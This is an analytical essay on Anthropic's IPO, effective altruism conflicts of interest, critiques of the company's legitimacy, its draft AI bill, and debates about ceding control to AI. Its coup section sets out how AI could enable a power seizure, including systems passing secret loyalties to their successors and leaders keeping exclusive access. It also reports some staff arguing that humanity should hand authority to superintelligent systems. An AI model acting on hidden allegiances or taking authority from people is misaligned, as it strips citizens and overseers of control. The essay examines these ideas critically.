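Much of this money will never go to effective altruist groups, because the donors choose the charities. But suppose a research group expects $100 million in Anthropic shares from staff who admire its work, and is deciding whether to campaign for a halt to frontier AI. If the campaign succeeds and the share price halves, the expected gift loses $50 million in value. The donors might also feel attacked. These concerns could lead the group to decide that a milder policy is wiser, even if nobody tries to bribe it.

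Pledging wealth to charity doesn't necessarily solve this. A founder who gives away 80% of 240 million shares still keeps about $4 billion worth at the offer price. A founder who believes that a few thousand dollars can save a child's life also has a moral reason, as well as a selfish one, to want the share price to rise, and the moral reason is harder to recognise than ordinary greed.

The offering could also make donors and charities less financially dependent on Anthropic. Private shares are hard to sell, so before November the donors' giving depended on the company's success. A charity that receives public shares can sell them and then campaign for whatever it likes. Whether charities and donors sell will be a fair test of how seriously they take this conflict of interest.

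In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and effective altruism a dangerous cult that is about to receive billions. Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to effective altruist circles, cites the career of Sam Bankman-Fried, who is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. William MacAskill had urged Bankman-Fried to "earn to give", meaning to take a lucrative job and donate the proceeds, and had written that this could justify working even for "immoral organizations".

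Torres spends much of the essay on hypocrisy, citing an expensive estate near Oxford and a $10 million budget to promote MacAskill's book, which tells readers little about AI. "Basically an EA organization" is also too strong a description of a public company whose president disowns the label. But the comparison with earning to give is good. MacAskill defended taking a harmful job partly on the grounds that someone else would otherwise do it and give less away. People who justify building AI reason the same way, and Bankman-Fried's career is a warning about how much people can excuse with that reasoning.

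The movement still produces opponents of the AI companies, such as MIRI. Williams's charge therefore fits better if it is limited to the people with the most money and the best jobs, whose opposition would also matter most.

When Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character, he published a long explanation of his decision. He thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and he doubts that Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. He would also support efforts to stop any private company, including Anthropic, from imposing such a risk on everyone.

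He joined because he thinks the work is important. If a company is going to train a system that millions of people rely on and that may help build its successors, the values it is trained to have could matter a great deal. Someone who has spent years studying how such systems might deceive their makers may do that work better than whoever would otherwise get the job. He doesn't think working in a dangerous industry is always wrong, but he recognised that a job there could bias his views or make him less free to express them. He disclosed that he had shown the essay to the communications staff of both employers before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself.

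His argument doesn't require Anthropic to be good for the world. The company wouldn't close if one person refused to work there, so he only has to ask whether Claude will be better if he joins. That is a reasonable way for one person to choose a job. But a frontier company needs thousands of skilled people, and it will never have trouble finding them if every careful candidate reasons this way.

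## Who may hold such a position?

Some critics would object even if Anthropic kept its purpose, stayed ahead of its rivals and made powerful AI safe, because nobody outside the company chose it for the job. They argue that a small group has no right to decide for everyone, even if it decides well. This objection is about legitimacy, whereas the earlier ones were that the strategy fails or does harm.

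A surgeon who means well and operates skillfully still does wrong by operating on a patient who refused. Good intentions and skill are qualities of the surgeon, but consent has to come from the patient, and accountability requires someone else, such as a court or a medical board, who can investigate the surgeon and forbid further operations.

A company can act on good intentions by turning down money for the sake of its principles, as Anthropic has, and it can become more competent by hiring able people. Accountability is harder to achieve, because a company that picks its own overseers can usually limit or dismiss them. Anthropic, for example, controls what its evaluators can see.

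Consent is even harder to get. Anthropic's customers and shareholders chose to deal with the company, but a farmer in Peru who has never used a chatbot would die in an AI catastrophe like everyone else, and nobody has asked her permission. Airlines and nuclear plants also endanger strangers without asking each of them, but legislators decide how much risk is acceptable in those industries, and voters can replace the legislators. So the closest a company can get to public consent is permission under laws it doesn't control. Even American law would be an imperfect substitute, since about 96% of people live outside the United States and very few of them can vote for Congress.

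### The critics and their interests

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, makes the angriest version of the objection in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, an essay for *The Free Press* (Sankar, 2026). He compares effective altruists who warn about AI to Lenin's vanguard, a few revolutionaries who claimed "privileged insight into humanity's future" and believed this entitled them to make everyone else obey. He writes that the only thing the movement's institutions agree on about the future is that his readers should not control it.

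People who build AI because they don't trust anyone else with it do claim to see further than the public. Altman's 2015 list of five men who would decide how to use AI "for the good of the world" fits Sankar's description well, although Altman was not an effective altruist. But Lenin's party took power by force and shut down an elected assembly, whereas Anthropic and most of the people Sankar attacks ask elected legislatures for laws. Sankar's other complaint is that they want to restrict Americans' access to AI. He could say the same of a law that most Americans supported, so this complaint is about what the rules should be, not who may make them.

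Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put it more bluntly at a technology conference in Paris in June 2025, saying Amodei believed that AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei replied in a podcast interview that he had never said anything like it, and called the claim an outrageous lie. His public writing supports him. The race to the top depends on other companies imitating Anthropic, and the chip controls he favours are meant to hold back authoritarian states, not OpenAI or Google.

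Karpf, by contrast, grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, which he would not say of Altman or Musk. But he objects that good intentions bend in predictable ways. He argues that Amodei can revise his proposals whenever they get in Anthropic's way, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering. Karpf would rather rely on public authorities, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. The commission has since confirmed that it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

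Sankar and Huang both have money at stake. Palantir sells AI software to governments and armed forces, so strict limits on AI could reduce its sales. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies in the race and would like to sell more in China, which Amodei wants to prevent. Palantir also agreed in 2024 to offer Anthropic's Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies, and Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest in Anthropic. These interests are a reason to check what Sankar and Huang say about Amodei, but the question of who authorised him still needs an answer.

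People who doubt that superintelligence is coming can make the same objection. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wants AI research to continue but calls for intervention against the "eccentric" way a small group of companies is pursuing it. He was finally prompted to do so by Anthropic employees who implied, as he read them, that they would risk a catastrophe to realise their vision. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, asks why the economy and the future of democracy should depend on cult-like beliefs. She starts with SpaceX's pitch to investors, so she is criticising the industry and not only its cautious members. The builders are gambling with other people's lives if they are right about superintelligence, and even if they are wrong, they are directing an enormous share of investment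 towards something the public never chose.

### How AI could help a few people seize power

A company's good character matters less if its technology lets a few people escape every outside check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could make this possible once it surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They think leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could succeed even in an established democracy.

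A leader who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person would no longer need their agreement. Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could direct its systems to build successors with a hidden allegiance, and those successors could pass it on to their own, until armed forces were using systems that would act against the state. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. The third danger is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

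By 2030, the biggest AI company could have enough computing power to run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker, if AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does. This range comes from a forecast used by Davidson and colleagues that the company's computers could perform about 10²³ operations per second, compared with estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for a human brain. Even one million is almost 190 times the number of people Anthropic employs.

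Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power, but they don't assume that such a leader is a villain. In a footnote they list possible motives, including the belief that failing to seize power would lead to a global catastrophe. A founder who started a company because they expected others to build AI recklessly already holds a milder version of that belief. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* worried that leaders who feared someone else's coup would install their own allies at AI companies or speed up the race with China. OpenAI's founders reasoned a little like this when they set out to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis.

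Some of a careful company's precautions also increase the danger. Keeping a model internal because it is too dangerous to sell leaves the few people who run the company in control of it. Alignment research could also increase the danger if it only makes a system obey whoever controls its training. Automation removes a check on the company's leaders, because human staff can threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and AI systems doing the same work might not.

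Amodei acknowledged the problem in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He included AI companies among the groups that might misuse powerful AI to gain control, and wrote that the main thing they lack is the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, instructs it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. That is a good rule, and few companies would write down that their own product should disobey them. But Anthropic also controls Claude's training, so a leader who wanted an obedient version could try to make one.

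For this reason Davidson and colleagues recommend independent audits for secret loyalties, security that holds even against senior executives, and public information about how companies use their computing power. They also want companies to share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, so that no group has sole access to them.

Sharing dangerous AI systems is also risky. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos spread, a smaller group will be able to disrupt a state at an opportune moment. The best compromise is probably to share dangerous systems with institutions that can check one another, such as courts, legislatures, government agencies and outside auditors, but not with everyone. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with a limited group of defenders,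 but it chose them itself.

### Anthropic's draft bill

If consent has to come through law, it matters who writes the law. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. Critics have accused Anthropic of attempting this both by asking for rules so costly that small competitors can't comply and by asking for rules so weak that they hardly restrain anyone.

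In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for strong rules. He explained that Anthropic had earlier supported mainly transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a badly aimed law could impose pointless work while missing the real dangers. He wrote that the risks had now arrived, and he proposed regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's. Companies would have to put frontier models through technical tests and audits, and the government would block or reverse the release of any model that failed to meet high safety standards.

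On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Companies could pay them if the payment didn't depend on the results.

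In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) explains why these powers would be hard to use. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what made a model safe. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's or the evaluators' judgement. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", noted that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

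The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought it would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law. But Hashim found that the draft improved on the leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, in some ways, including better provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

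The June essay and the October draft differ widely. An aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator before a new design can carry passengers, and the regulator would never approve an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing. Under the October draft, a company could release a model unless the government proved in court that disaster was imminent. If officials believed a model had a 1% chance of helping someone kill a million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, but a 1% chance at some unknown date might not count as an imminent risk.

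Anthropic's explanation changed. In October a spokesperson told *Politico* that the bill represented proposals the company had advocated since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Days later its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In the statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino added that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas written as legislation, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas on pacing were so new.

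On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he described it as short of a formal bill, said his team had gone beyond the intended task, and conceded that its language on state laws was too broad. He also promised to join the company's lobbying personally. This is a believable account of a mistake, but an uncomfortable one for a company that justifies leading the field partly by its influence on policy, because the company used that influence to promote a text its chief executive hadn't read.

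The draft is poor evidence that Anthropic wanted to shut out its rivals, since OpenAI and Google would have had the same protections. It points much more strongly to the other kind of capture, in which an industry gets rules that burden it little. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone.

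Anthropic had some reason for that fear, because the government had declared it a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude. A company in that position could reasonably want a court to check an agency that might punish it for political reasons. But the draft could have kept the court and required it to weigh the danger of leaving a model on the market. Protecting companies from political abuse doesn't require self-certified evaluators either.

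Congress now has stronger proposals, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive provisions | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October draft | A court can block a model that poses an imminent, catastrophic risk | Overridden in part |
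| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Kept |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for what models do to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Kept |

The MONITOR Act is closest to the aviation model in Amodei's June essay, and the SAFE AI Act is closest to the speed limits in his November one, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Both give Anthropic a chance to show that it will support strong rules written by someone else. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in *National Review*, Terry (2026) complains that Amodei keeps asking the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company,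 and reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. A company can properly propose a law, and legislators need advice from people who understand the technology, but the danger is that they will adopt the advice without finding anyone able to contradict it.

### Handing decisions to AI

A law could settle which people control AI and still leave open how much control people should keep. Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 25 November) that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once an AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

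Mills also collected Amodei's past remarks. In February 2026, Amodei said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024, he imagined AI systems leading research and giving orders to people, and a possible economy in which AI systems distributed resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward. He has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

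Rivals objected in public without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common in AI safety circles, but that only some who expect it think it would be good. Wang and Altman are competing to build the same kind of system, so objecting requires little of them unless they also limit what that system may do.

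Amodei rejected Axios's implication that he favours surrendering human free will, calling it "absurd" in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, and one that governs society. Axios stood by its report.

His distinction is sound, and it answers the driving example. Passengers choose to ride in a driverless car, regulators license it, and a city can later ban it if it proves dangerous. An AI that allocated income would be governing, however well it did the job, and a society that depended on it might find it very hard to take the power back. Amodei described that economy as one possibility, not a plan, but the distinction would rule it out unless voters kept control of the system.

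Competition might also lead to a handover that nobody wanted. Amodei told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries used them first. Companies face similar pressure. A company that followed the AI2040 notes and handed even strategic decisions to its models would be making one of the most important choices in history on everyone's behalf, possibly within a few weeks and without telling them.

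### If careful people stayed out

Public regulation is the obvious alternative to trusting a company, because voters can remove the people who make the rules. But Davidson and colleagues put heads of state among the people most likely to seize power with AI, and advise governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless other risks make one necessary. A government can regulate several companies without running the most powerful systems itself, and courts and legislators can oversee the regulator. Congress has not passed a law to set this up, and some company will have the most capable AI in the meantime.

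The best defence of a careful company is that if it stayed out, people who are no more accountable would still hold the same power. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes. Google's two founders hold about half the votes in its parent company, and Musk controls the company that owns xAI. Chinese developers answer to a government that nobody can vote out. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, the farmer in Peru would have no more say than before, and the people deciding for her might be more careless.

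This defence works better than any claim that Anthropic's founders deserve their position, because it doesn't require them to have a mandate. It justifies taking part only until something more legitimate is available, so a company that relies on it has a duty to help bring about laws that would limit its own power. The October draft failed by that standard, and Amodei's promise to lobby for stronger rules gives him a chance to do better.

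The defence does not justify getting far ahead either. Davidson and colleagues think the danger of a coup is significantly higher when one project has no close competitors, so another careful company near the front can make everyone safer by keeping power divided. A company that left all its rivals behind would lose that justification, because it would have become the concentration of power it was supposed to prevent.
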